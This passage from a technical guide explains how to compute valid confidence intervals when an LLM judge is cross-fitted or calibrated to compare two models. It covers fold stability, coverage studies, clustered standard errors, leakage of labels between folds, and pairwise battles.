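With out-of-fold scores, the estimate of A's lead is centred on $\theta$ however bad the judge is, but a confidence interval must also have the right width. In the comparison with 200 labelled and 1,800 unlabelled items, the standard error of 0.037 was calculated as if the fitted judge were fixed. Coverage is defined over repeated evaluations, each with a new sample of 200 labelled items and therefore a different judge, so the standard error must be correct when the judge varies.

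### The variance of the paired estimate

Suppose an evaluator could fit the judge on many independent labelled sets, each as large as the training data for one fold, and average the resulting scores. Write $\hat D^*$ for A's lead on an item according to this average judge. Zrnic and Candès prove a central limit theorem for cross-prediction: under a condition explained below, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with variance

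$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D - \hat D^*)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat D^*)}{N}.$$

The first term is the noise in the correction, and the second is the noise in the judge's average over the unlabelled items. The formula is the same as for a fixed judge, except that it uses the average judge instead. It has no extra term for the variation of the fitted judges around their average. With a PPI++ weight, $\lambda\hat D^*$ replaces $\hat D^*$ in both terms.

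The first variance has to be computed from the gaps in the paired difference. If the gaps for A's answers and for B's answers each have a standard deviation of 0.42, and the correlation between them is 0.3, the gap in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.50. Treating the two sets of gaps as uncorrelated would give 0.59. The gaps are correlated because a judge that misreads a prompt tends to make the same error on both answers, and that shared error cancels in the difference.

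The evaluator doesn't have the average judge and must approximate it. One way, which needs no extra training, is to use the standard deviation of the out-of-fold gaps for the first term. For the second term, the evaluator averages each unlabelled item's scores over the $K$ versions and takes the standard deviation of those averages. Zrnic and Candès instead train additional models on random subsets of the labelled data (30 of them in their simulations). They average these models' predictions on the unlabelled items and take each model's gaps only from items outside its training subset. For a fine-tuned judge, training 30 additional models means 30 more rounds of fine-tuning.

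### Why the folds are not independent

With 200 labels and five folds, each version of the judge trains on 160 items, and any two versions share 120 of them. A few odd labels in one fold therefore affect four of the five versions. Each label affects its own item's gap directly, and it also affects the gaps in every other fold because it helps train the judge used there.

The textbook derivation of a standard error assumes independent terms. With a single split, the gaps are independent once we hold the judge fixed. This doesn't work with rotating folds. The five versions of the judge were together trained on every label, so holding them all fixed would also restrict the labels.

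Some of this dependence is harmless. For example, a judge might ignore the answers and always predict the average $D_i$ of its training items. If the labels in fold 1 happen to favour A, the other four versions predict a larger lead, and the gaps in their folds shrink. But those versions raise the judge's average on the unlabelled items by the same amount. The two changes cancel, so the estimate is the plain average of the 200 labels, and the formula gives its usual standard error. Any error that a version makes equally on all items cancels in this way. The remaining risk comes from differences between versions that vary from item to item.

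### The stability condition

The theorem requires this disagreement to vanish. In the notation for paired differences, the condition is that

$$E\left[\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat D^{(-k)} - \hat D^* \,\big|\, \text{version } k\big)}\right] \to 0$$

as $n$ grows. The variance is over new items, with the fitted version held fixed, so a shift common to all items doesn't count. If the number of folds stays fixed, the disagreement may vanish at any rate. More folds make the condition stricter. With one item per fold, $K$ equals $n$, and the variance has to shrink faster than $1/n$.

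Zrnic and Candès concede that the condition is hard to verify for complex models and rely on the good coverage in their experiments. The condition can fail for realistic judges. If an evaluator searches over two equally good prompts, chance determines which one is selected in each fold, no matter how many labels there are. The estimate remains unbiased when folds use different prompts, but if the two prompts rate items differently, the versions of the judge never converge and the theorem no longer applies.

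A constructed example shows how this can lower coverage. Half of all items are coding prompts and half are writing prompts. The evaluator uses two folds and has unlimited unlabelled items. The judge's only error is that it overrates A by 0.10 on whichever kind of prompt is more common in its training fold and underrates A by 0.10 on the other kind. Swapping a few labelled items can change which kind is more common, and this reverses the sign of the judge's error on every item.

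If coding prompts are more common in both folds, both versions overrate A on most of the items they score, and both folds lower the correction. If coding prompts are more common in one fold and writing prompts in the other, both versions underrate A on most of the items they score, and both folds raise the correction. The two errors never offset each other, but the formula assumes they do about half the time. The estimate is still unbiased, but its true variance is 64% higher than the formula's, and a nominal 95% interval has coverage of $0.95^2$, or about 90%.

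An evaluator can check for this problem because every unlabelled item has $K$ scores, one from each version of the judge. If the evaluator subtracts each version's average from its scores, the remaining disagreement on an item measures instability. The versions share most of their training data, so they disagree less than independently fitted ones would. For a judge that responds smoothly to its labels, multiplying the standard deviation of the disagreement by $\sqrt{K-1}$ roughly corrects for this. With five folds, a standard deviation of 0.05 suggests about 0.10 between independent versions, which is small next to gaps with a standard deviation of 0.50.

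### Cross-validation has a different target

The correction term is a form of cross-validation, which estimates a learner's error by averaging its errors on left-out folds. Zrnic and Candès took their approach from Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020). *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* shows that a central limit theorem holds for cross-validation under either of two conditions when the data are independent draws from one population.

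The first condition, "loss stability", concerns how much the loss on a new item changes, beyond any change in the average loss, when one training observation is replaced with a fresh one and the model is refit. The mean square of this change must shrink faster than $1/n$ (if the variance of the loss does not vanish). The condition works for any number of folds. Bayle and colleagues cite results that put the mean square at order $1/n^2$ for stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, though fine-tuning a large model may not satisfy the assumptions behind those results. The second condition is much weaker when the number of folds is fixed, and is essentially the same as the condition for cross-prediction.

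Bayle and colleagues' cross-validation interval instead targets the "k-fold test error", the average error that the $K$ fitted models would make on new data. This target depends on the sample, since another sample would give other models. The interval is not an interval for the error of a final model trained on all the data, or for the learner's average error over many possible training sets, although people often read it that way.

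This problem does not affect the estimate of A's lead. The correction term alone estimates a k-fold test error, which depends on the versions of the judge that the evaluator happened to fit. The judge's average on the unlabelled items depends on those versions in the opposite way, so the two effects cancel and the sum is centred on $\theta$.

Ordinary cross-validation intervals can have coverage far below their nominal level. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports a series of experiments on 2,047 datasets, including a test of the interval that people usually report. For each dataset, Roth set aside half the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, and measured AUC, which is how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The interval was the mean of the five fold scores plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt 5$. Over three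 learners and about 1,800 usable datasets, these nominal 95% intervals contained the AUC from the held-out half only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier appropriate for five scores raised coverage to 70%, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt 5$ raised it to about 87%.

The overlap between training sets, which Roth blames for the shortfall, can't be the only cause. The held-out AUC is also an estimate, and if it is about as noisy as the cross-validated one, even a valid 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Using 1.96 with a standard deviation computed from five numbers would lower that to about 76%, even if the folds were independent. The remaining 21 points probably come from the overlap and from the difference between the quantity the interval is meant to cover and the one the held-out half measures.

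Part of this failure can carry over to A's lead. An evaluator who computes the lead separately in each of five folds and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt 5$ is also relying on only five numbers. With a multiplier of 1.96, coverage would be about 88% at best, and the noise that all five estimates share from the same unlabelled items would lower it further. Using the spread of all 200 gaps avoids both problems. Dependence between folds also carries over if the judge is unstable, as with the coding and writing prompts, but the mismatch of targets doesn't. The whole failure does apply when an evaluator puts this kind of interval around the judge's cross-validated agreement with human raters.

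### Treating a fitted calibration as fixed

*Causal Judge Evaluation* measured how much coverage an evaluator loses by ignoring the noise in a calibration map. The researchers drew 5,000 English prompts at random from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 with complete data. Five model configurations answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt (its standing instructions)
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
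- the same model with a changed system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- an adversarial configuration that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers

GPT-4.1 nano judged each answer. The reference score came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer. The researchers used only some of GPT-5's scores as labels and repeated each evaluation with 50 random seeds.

Intervals from the raw judge scores missed the true average in all 50 seeds, so their coverage was 0%. For calibrated scores, the researchers compared three methods at several sample sizes, again aiming for 95% coverage.

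| Prompts | Share labelled | Calibration treated as fixed | Jackknife | Refitting bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 21% | 85% | 93% |
| 250 | 25% | 43% | 86% | 97% |
| 500 | 5% | 28% | 89% | 97% |
| 500 | 25% | 40% | 84% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 35% | 83% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 99% |

The first method averages the calibrated scores and computes the standard error from their spread, as if the map were known. With 1,000 prompts and 5% labelled, uncertainty about the map made up roughly 90% of the total variance. Leaving it out would by itself reduce coverage to about 47%. Measured coverage was 21%, so bias in the calibrated average probably contributed too.

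The jackknife adds an estimate of the missing variance. The evaluator leaves out one fold of labels at a time, refits the map and recomputes the average, which gives $K$ estimates $\hat V_{-k}$ with mean $\bar V$. The additional variance is

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat V_{-k} - \bar V\right)^2.$$

If five such estimates are 0.748, 0.750, 0.751, 0.753 and 0.748, the formula gives an additional standard error of about 0.004. The estimates differ little because they share most of their labels, so the formula uses nearly the full sum of the squared deviations rather than their average. The jackknife corrects the width of the interval but does not remove the bias in the estimate at its centre.

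The refitting bootstrap changes both the estimate and the interval. The estimate becomes the average calibrated score, using a map fitted to all the labels, plus the average out-of-fold gap on the labelled answers. To get the interval, the researchers drew prompts with replacement, refitted the map and recomputed the estimate, repeating this 2,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these estimates. Coverage was 93% to 99%, and 500 repetitions did about as well as 2,000. With only fifty seeds, each figure is uncertain by up to three percentage points, so most of the differences within the last column could be chance.

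Since the bootstrap method changed two things at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gaps and how much from refitting. The comparison also omits the corrected estimate with the simple variance formula, which needs no refitting beyond the folds. In theory, that formula should be enough for a stable judge in a large sample, because the spread of the gaps already reflects the errors of the fitted map.

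The setting was also easier than a typical comparison. The reference scores came from GPT-5, a language model from the same company as the judge, and human ratings would probably agree with the judge less. GPT-5 scored each answer only once, so randomness in its output adds some noise to the reference. The researchers left the adversarial configuration out of the coverage figures because it was designed to break the calibration, and it failed their audit of whether the map suited each configuration.

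The coverage figures apply to each configuration's own average score (its level), not to differences between configurations. Good coverage for two levels doesn't guarantee good coverage for their difference, which depends on how the two errors are correlated. If the map scores both models 0.02 too high, both levels are off by 0.02 but the difference is unaffected. Combining the two standard errors as if the estimates were uncorrelated would then make the interval for the difference too wide. The bootstrap can account for the correlation if the evaluator computes both averages in every repetition, subtracts one from the other, and takes percentiles of the differences.

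### Copies of the same item

When judges are refitted on each bootstrap sample, drawing with replacement can put several copies of an item in the sample. If the evaluator assigns these copies to folds at random, a judge will often train on one copy and score another. With five folds, about 55% of the items in a left-out fold would have a copy in the training data, and a judge could have memorised their labels. Assigning folds by item identifier, as in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, keeps all copies of an item in the same fold.

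Roth reran five-fold cross-validation on bootstrap samples and got intervals with 67% coverage for logistic regression and only 22% for decision trees. Roth attributes this to the instability of trees. But copies of the same row on both sides of the split seem a likelier cause, if the bootstrap did not keep them together. In a separate experiment on duplicated rows, Roth found that unrestricted trees gained more from duplicates than the five other learners at most duplication rates.

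### A simulation with human ratings

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* tested a cross-fitted calibration against real human ratings. The researchers took 4,501 workers' ratings of AI answers to 515 workplace tasks and treated them as the whole population. In each of 500 repetitions, they revealed the ratings for a random 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the tasks and estimated the population's average rating and share of acceptable answers. They fitted an isotonic map with five folds, measured the gaps out of fold, and added a term for the noise in fitting the map. For three LLM judges and a simple word-frequency predictor, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true values between 92% and 98% of the time. The bias never exceeded 0.013, on a nine-point scale for the average rating.

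These are levels again, and for a fixed set of tasks. When the evaluator labels part of a fixed set, the uncertainty comes only from the unlabelled part, so the researchers multiplied the human-only standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{labelled tasks}}{515}}$$

and made the same kind of adjustment for the corrected estimates. With half the tasks labelled, this shrinks the standard error by 29%. The adjustment is right for the average over this particular benchmark, but not for the wider population of tasks.

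The calibrated intervals were again wider than those from human ratings alone, even though the two estimates varied about equally across repetitions. A plausible reason is the additional term for fitting the map. The researchers call this term a heuristic, and it probably counts some of the noise twice, since errors in the map already show up in the gaps. An evaluator who uses the correction term should therefore be wary of adding a jackknife variance, which is meant for estimates without the correction.

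### Few labels

In the same simulation, the human-only intervals, which used no judge, had coverage between 90% and 97%. At the smallest budget, only about 26 tasks had labels. With so few observations, the estimated standard deviation is imprecise, and averages of skewed data may be far from normally distributed.

When the judge is rarely wrong, a small labelled sample can make the interval too narrow. Suppose a judge agrees with the reference difference on 95% of items, and every mistake favours A by one point, so its mean error is 0.05. If the evaluator labels 40 items, the chance that none of them shows a mistake is $0.95^{40}$, or 13%. Every gap is then zero, and so are the correction and the first term of the variance. With 1,800 unlabelled items, the interval extends only about 0.02 on either side of the estimate and almost always misses the true difference. Coverage therefore can't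 be much above 87%. The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling 40 zeros gives only zeros. With 200 labels, the chance of seeing no mistakes falls to about 0.004%.

With 20 labels and five folds, cross-fitting also trains each version of the judge on only 16 items, so each version is likely to be unstable. An evaluator with so few labels may do better with a judge fixed in advance, because its gaps are independent without splitting the labels into folds.

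### Variation from the random split

Changing the folds changes only the judge's adjustment to the label-only average, so the effect on A's lead depends on how much the fitted versions differ. If independently fitted versions typically differ from the average judge by 0.10 on an item, changing the folds moves an estimate based on 200 labels by at most about $0.10/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.007, which is a fifth of the standard error in the worked example. If they typically differ by 0.50, changing the folds can move the estimate by as much as the standard error.

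Since the gaps come from the fitted versions, their spread already includes much of this variation, but it doesn't account for choosing among splits after seeing the results. Roth found that reporting the best of ten random seeds instead of their average raised AUC by a mean of 0.045, though the effect nearly vanished in samples of 5,000 rows. Most evaluators have fewer labels than that, so they should fix the seed beforehand.

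### Computing the interval

For randomly labelled, independent items, the calculation is as follows.

1. Before seeing any results, choose five or ten folds and assign each item to one by a fixed function of its identifier. Keep both models' answers to an item together.
2. For each fold, repeat every fitting step that uses labels on the other folds. Use the resulting version to score the left-out labelled items and all the unlabelled items.
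3. For each labelled item, compute the gap $g_i = D_i - \hat D_i^{(-k)}$. For each unlabelled item, compute $u_j$, the average of $\hat D_j^{(-k)}$ over the $K$ versions.
4. Add the two averages to get the estimate, $\hat\theta = \bar u + \bar g$.
5. Compute the standard deviations $s_g$ and $s_u$ and report

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_g^2}{n} + \frac{s_u^2}{N}}.$$

With few labels, the interval should use the multiplier from a $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom instead of 1.96. For 20 labels, the multiplier is 2.09. If only a handful of gaps differ from zero, more labels are needed. If the versions of the judge disagree on the unlabelled items by nearly as much as the gaps vary, it is better to use a simpler judge or one fixed in advance. When refitting takes seconds, as with a calibration map, the analyst should also run the bootstrap. Each repetition draws items with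 replacement, keeps copies in the same fold, and repeats steps 2 to 4. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of A's lead over 2,000 repetitions give a second interval, and the analyst should decide in advance which of the two to report. When refitting is slow, the analyst should instead repeat steps 2 to 5 with a few other fold assignments chosen in advance, and report the median lead with the standard error that double machine learning uses for repeated splits.

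## Items, answers and models that are not independent

The interval for A's lead treats the labelled items as independent, but an evaluation can have far fewer independent items than rows of data. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 user requests derived from 60 originals. The researchers ran each request ten times, so each model has 6,000 runs but only 60 independent units. As with the *DROP* passages, overlooking this makes the standard error too small. It can also put versions of the same request in different folds, so the judge may learn something in training about the requests it later scores.

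### Choosing the independent unit

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Which grouping matters depends on how the evaluator collected the data as well as on which scores are correlated, a point that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from the econometrics literature. If someone picked 50 documents and wrote ten questions about each, the independent unit is the document. For the usual sources of dependence, this gives the following rules:

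| Source of dependence | Independent unit | Folds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer each prompt | Prompt | Keep both answers together | From the differences $D_i$ |
| Each model answers several times | Prompt | Keep all answers together | Average the answers to each prompt first |
| Prompts share a document or code repository | Document or repository | Keep the whole family together | Clustered formula (below) |
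| The judge scores each answer several times | Still the prompt or family | Keep all runs together | Average the runs first |
| Many models answer the same prompts | Still the prompt or family | Keep all models' answers together | From the differences for each pair of models |

When two clustering levels seem plausible, such as the file and the repository, the broader one is safer if there are enough clusters. The clustered formula allows any pattern of correlation inside a cluster, so clustering by repository also accounts for correlation within files. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes several procedures for choosing the level.

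*GYROval* also argues that ranking language models requires treating the models as clusters, and warns that with only 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Clustering by model is reasonable for a claim about models in general, such as whether larger ones hold different values. But an evaluator who asks whether A beats B hasn't drawn those two models at random, so the prompt is still the unit of analysis. Sharing prompts does make the comparisons correlated. If the prompts happen to suit A, its leads over B, C and D all rise, so three wins on one benchmark are weaker evidence than wins on three separate ones.

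### Five hundred prompts with five answers each

Suppose each model answers every prompt $K$ times, and $p_i^A$ is A's chance of getting prompt $i$ right. If the evaluator has reference labels for everything, the variance of A's average lead over $n$ prompts is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p^A - p^B) + \frac{E[p^A(1-p^A)] + E[p^B(1-p^B)]}{K}\right].$$

The first term exists because some prompts favour A and others favour B, and only more prompts can reduce it. The second comes from random variation in individual answers, and either more prompts or more answers per prompt will reduce it.

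Miller considers a model whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\mathrm{Var}(p) = 1/12$ and $E[p(1-p)] = 1/6$. For two such models whose chances have a correlation of 0.5, the first term in the brackets is 1/12. With five answers, the second is 1/15, so their sum is 0.15. With 500 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.15/500}$, or 1.73 percentage points.

An evaluator who instead treats the 2,500 pairs of answers as independent gets $\sqrt{(1/12 + 1/3)/2500}$, or 1.29 points. That happens to be the standard error that unlimited answers to each prompt would give. The ratio follows from the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

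$$1 + \rho(m-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of observations per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between two of them. Here $\rho$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 5, which gives 1.8, so the 2,500 pairs are worth about 1,390 independent ones.

If the prompts also come in families, averaging by prompt is not enough. Miller's clustered formula for a paired difference comes down to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i - \bar D)\Big)^2},$$

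where $c$ runs over the families. The evaluator adds up the deviations within each family before squaring. If A does unusually well on every question about a document, the deviations reinforce one another and the total is large. Suppose the 500 prompts belong to 50 families of ten, and the differences within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9 and the true standard error rises to 2.39 points. The normal approximation gives these figures for nominal 95% intervals:

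| Standard error computed from | Coverage, unrelated prompts | Coverage, families of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 answer pairs | 86% | 71% |
| 500 prompt averages | 95% | 84% |
| 50 family totals | about 95% | about 95% |

The size of the adjustment varies widely. On *MGSM*, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, Miller found that clustering raised a model's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On *RACE-H*, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51. These figures are for single models. The adjustment for a difference between two models could be smaller, because a passage's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both.

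That cancellation can mislead an evaluator who fits a statistical model of the scores instead. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a statistical model in which each family of questions raises or lowers every language model's score by the same amount. Subtracting B's score from A's removes that amount, so the differences within a family are uncorrelated by assumption. If some families favour A and others favour B, the statistical model also needs a term for each combination of family and language model. Miller's formula doesn't need these terms because it works directly from the differences.

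Another option is to resample whole clusters. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, drew 489 source clusters with replacement from the 489 in its data and computed percentile intervals from the results.

### Clusters in the corrected estimate

When labelled and unlabelled items come from the same documents, the judge's average and the correction term are no longer independent, and their variances don't simply add. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a standard error for this case. Take the gaps $g_i$ on the labelled items and the judge differences $u_j$ on the unlabelled ones, as in the formula for independent items. For the basic correction, the calculation is essentially to combine both for each cluster,

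$$T_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\substack{i \in c \\ \text{labelled}}}(g_i - \bar g) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\substack{j \in c \\ \text{unlabelled}}}(u_j - \bar u),$$

and then report $\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2}$ as the standard error.

The researchers tested clustered intervals on Japanese television news, estimating how often the prime minister was on screen. They used 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts, with human labels and face-recognition output for each frame. The system's errors had a correlation of 0.50 within a broadcast. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored this clustering covered the true share only 25% to 54% of the time. Clustered intervals covered it 93% to 95% of the time in every setting except the one where only 5% of the broadcasts, about 113, were labelled, each in full. Coverage there fell to 88%.

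With 5% of frames labelled, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with labelling scattered frames. An evaluator who can label 200 pairs of answers will therefore usually learn more from one pair on each of 200 prompts than from five pairs on each of 40.

Broska and Howes assume that the predictor is fixed in advance. Their formula probably also works for a stable cross-fitted judge, but the folds need extra care when only some of a prompt's answers have labels. If one of A's five answers to a prompt has a label, any judge version trained on that label has an advantage in scoring the other four. The evaluator should score every answer to a prompt, labelled or not, with a version trained on no labels from that prompt.

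### How labels leak between answers

A constructed example shows how serious such a leak can be. Models A and B both fail the same one prompt in five and answer the rest correctly. A's wrong answers have visible faults, but B's look as convincing as its right ones. A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts does best on new prompts by accepting every answer from B, since four in five are right. It therefore gives A an average of 0.80 and B 1.00. The judge difference (A minus B) is −0.20 and the true difference is 0, so the correction term should be +0.20.

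The evaluator has 400 labelled answers, two for each of 200 prompts, and assigns the answers to five folds at random without regard to the prompts. For about 80% of prompts, the two answers land in different folds, so the judge version that scores B's answer has trained on A's answer to the same prompt and its label. If the judge is flexible enough to memorize that A got the prompt wrong, it will reject B's answer too. This happens on about 32 of the 40 trap prompts, and the judge wrongly accepts B's answer on only about 8.

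| Folds | Judge difference, unlabelled | Correction term | Estimate of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| By answer | −0.20 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| By prompt | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.00 |

When folds are assigned by answer, the evaluator concludes that B leads by 16 points, although the models are tied. No judge version trained on an answer it scored, so a check for repeated answers alone would miss the problem. Using more folds makes the leak worse. With ten, the two answers to a prompt are in different folds 90% of the time, and the correction shrinks to 0.02. Assigning folds by prompt removes the leak, because every judge version then scores B's answer without having trained on a label for that prompt, just as it does on the unlabelled prompts.

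A judge that gives probabilities fails less visibly, because the leak doesn't bias the estimate. On new prompts, it would give B's answers an 80% chance of being right, which is correct on average. But when the judge has learned a prompt's difficulty from A's label, it predicts B's label perfectly, so the gap between label and prediction is zero. With 200 labelled prompts and a very large unlabelled set, the reported standard error would be about 1.3 points when the true one is about 3.0, and the confidence interval would contain the true value about 58% of the time.

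This can also happen without fine-tuning. Some judges pick the most similar labelled answers as few-shot examples, and the answer most similar to B's will often be A's answer to the same prompt. Peyrot and Petit (2026) warn in *crossfit*, a description of a software package, that cross-fitting code is easy to "get almost right" while it silently leaks. Their automated tests record which folds were used to produce each prediction and check that the scored fold is never among them. An evaluator can run the same check on prompt identifiers.

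### Must folds keep clusters whole?

Most advice is to keep dependent observations in the same fold. Ahrens and colleagues, in their introduction to double machine learning, do this by treating everything recorded about one unit, such as all the yearly data on a person, as a single observation. For an evaluator, the equivalent observation is a prompt with all its answers.

*Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Chiang, Kato and colleagues, 2019) extends cross-fitting to data that cluster in two directions. Human ratings can cluster this way because two ratings may share a prompt, a rater or both. The ratings form a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each rater. The evaluator divides the rows and the columns into $K$ groups each, which makes $K^2$ blocks. The judge that scores a block is trained only on ratings that share neither a row group nor a column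 group with it. With five groups each way, the evaluator fits 25 judges, each on 64% of the data. The standard error includes the covariance between any two ratings in the same row or column. Precision depends on the smaller of the two dimensions, so a study with four raters gives little information about raters in general, however many prompts they label. If the same rater grades both models' answers to a prompt, though, strictness that applies equally to both has no effect on $D_i$.

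Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the Use of Cross-Fitting in Causal Machine Learning with Correlated Units*, argue that all this care is usually unnecessary. They point out that cross-fitting has a narrower job than cross-validation. It only has to make the overfitting term negligible, and an average of correlated quantities can still shrink to zero if the correlations are limited. They prove that ordinary random splitting is enough under three conditions:

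1. A central limit theorem holds for the correlated data, with a variance that shrinks as the error in the fitted function does.
2. The mean squared error of the fitted scoring formula shrinks faster than $1/r_n$, where $r_n$ is $\sqrt n$ for weakly dependent data. The average is over the joint distribution of training and held-out data, so it includes any relation between them.
3. Training and held-out data are not so closely tied that some combinations are impossible together but possible separately. Perfectly correlated observations violate this.

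The leak satisfies the first half of condition 1, since each answer is related to only one other and averages of the labels behave normally. It fails condition 2 because the judge's scores never converge to one fixed rule. However many prompts the evaluator adds, the judge will reject about 16% of B's labelled answers that it would have accepted on an unlabelled prompt. The leak also fails condition 3, because two answers to the same prompt share the prompt word for word.

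The theorem also leaves part of the problem to a separate assumption, because it only compares the held-out errors with their expected value given the training data. In the example, that expected value is itself wrong for new prompts, because the training data include A's labels. Balkus and colleagues call this part the "nuisance bias" and require the researcher to control it separately. In a comparison of two models, random labelling normally controls this bias, but only if the judge treats labelled and unlabelled prompts alike.

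Splitting by answer would be harmless in large samples if the learner were a straight-line calibration map that used only the judge's scores. One label from the same prompt barely changes the line, and two answers to that prompt need not have any input exactly in common. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the learner, and it would be a mistake to assume that a result for learners that converge also holds for a judge that can memorise prompts.

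The simulations on each side fit this reading. In *Double Machine Learning meets Panel Data*, Fuhr and Papies (2024) found that dependence between folds had little effect on the accuracy of their estimates, but they did not study confidence intervals. Balkus and colleagues simulated two-way clusters and found that Chiang and colleagues' method gave substantially more bias and variance than random splitting in small samples, presumably because it leaves less data for training. The difference disappeared in larger samples. Balkus and colleagues' proof for two-way clusters assumes that clusters stay below a fixed size, but in a complete grid of raters and prompts, the clusters grow with the grid.

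Keeping two answers to the same prompt in the same fold doesn't reduce the training data, because each judge version trains on 80% of the labels however the evaluator forms the five folds. The choice is harder with two-way clusters or a few large families, where strict separation can exclude much of the training data. Balkus and colleagues agree that the standard error has to account for the correlation whichever split the evaluator uses.

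### Too few clusters to split

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 coding tasks from 12 repositories. With five folds, each judge version trains on nine or ten repositories and is tested on the other two or three, so the versions may differ a lot. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* offers a way to avoid splitting in such cases. The researcher fits the nuisance functions to all the data and uses them in an orthogonal score. The fitted functions very probably lie in a small region around the true ones, so the proof bounds the largest overfitting term that any function in that region could produce. If the region shrinks fast enough, the bound becomes negligible and reusing the data does no harm.

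This works only if the region doesn't contain too many different functions, which limits how complex the learner can be. A calibration map with a few coefficients should meet this condition, but a judge that can memorise 12 repositories should not. A judge fixed in advance is safer when there are few clusters or few labels.

Even without the split, the theory still relies on the number of clusters growing in every direction. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as a common minimum. The evaluator should choose the $t$ multiplier based on the number of clusters, which gives 2.20 for 12 clusters.

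### One judge for every item

A lenient judge is lenient on every item, so its errors are related across items. The correction term uses the labels to remove any error common to all items, so this leniency does not require treating the whole evaluation as one cluster. If the judge adds an error $S$ to A's lead on every item, the average over the unlabelled items is too high by $S$ and the correction subtracts the same $S$, so the interval needs no allowance for it.

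Without labels, $S$ stays in the estimate but doesn't affect the spread of the scores, because it shifts all of them equally. Suppose $S$ averages zero across the judges the evaluator might have chosen, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 10,000 items and a judge difference whose standard deviation is 0.5, the reported standard error is 0.5 points. The nominal 95% interval then covers the true lead only about 25% of the time. Clustering by prompt or document doesn't help. In the television study, intervals from the face-recognition output alone had coverage of about 20% even with clustered standard errors, because the system missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances.

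Using several judges reduces the problem, but the sample size for $S$ is then the number of judges. Three independent judges would reduce the 3 points to 1.7, but judges built from similar language models are unlikely to be independent, and any error they all share remains.

The cancellation requires the same judge to score both the labelled and unlabelled items. If a provider updates the judge after the evaluator has scored the labelled items but before the unlabelled ones, the two values of $S$ differ and the correction is wrong. Similarly, if each repeated run uses its own randomly chosen wording of the rubric, every run should score both sets.

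### Head-to-head battles

In head-to-head evaluations such as Chatbot Arena, each model appears in many battles against many opponents. If the models are fixed and every battle has its own prompt, answers and voter, the outcomes are still independent. They become dependent when battles share a prompt, an answer or a voter.

Suppose five equally good models each answer 200 prompts once, and a judge compares every pair of answers. A then takes part in 800 battles, but with only 200 answers, and one poor answer can lose four battles. If the quality of the answers varies independently and the judge always picks the better one, A beats both C and D on a prompt when its answer is the best of the three. The chance of that is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for independent battles. The correlation between two of A's battles on the same prompt is therefore

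$$\frac{1/3 - 1/4}{1/4} = \frac{1}{3},$$

and with four battles per prompt the design effect is 2. The standard error of A's win rate is 2.5 points, not the 1.8 that the ordinary formula gives, and an interval based on 1.8 has 83% coverage. To compare A with B, the evaluator can subtract B's share of wins from A's on each prompt and use the spread of those 200 differences. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the two verdicts should be averaged first. If one user votes in many battles, the user is also a cluster.

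Battles on the same prompt also belong in the same fold. If a judge was trained on battles where A's answer beat B's and B's beat C's, it can predict that A's beats C's without comparing the two. The correction term would then make the judge look more accurate than it is on new prompts.

Shared models matter when the claim goes beyond the models in the data, for example to how well a judge predicts human votes for language models in general. Any two battles with a model in common may then be related. Balkus and colleagues have a version of their theorem for networks, which requires the number of links per observation to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. If every pair of $M$ models meets once, there are $n = M(M-1)/2$ battles, and each shares a model with $2(M-2)$ others, or about $2.8\sqrt n$. This number grows as fast as $\sqrt n$, so it narrowly fails the condition, and repeated battles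 between the same models make the problem worse. Chiang and colleagues point to separate theory for data on pairs.

The strict alternative is to hold out models as well as prompts. With 20 models in five groups of four, a judge that scores battles between two of the groups could train only on battles among the other 12 models. That leaves 66 of the 190 possible pairings for training.

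## Correcting the judge on one model with labels from another

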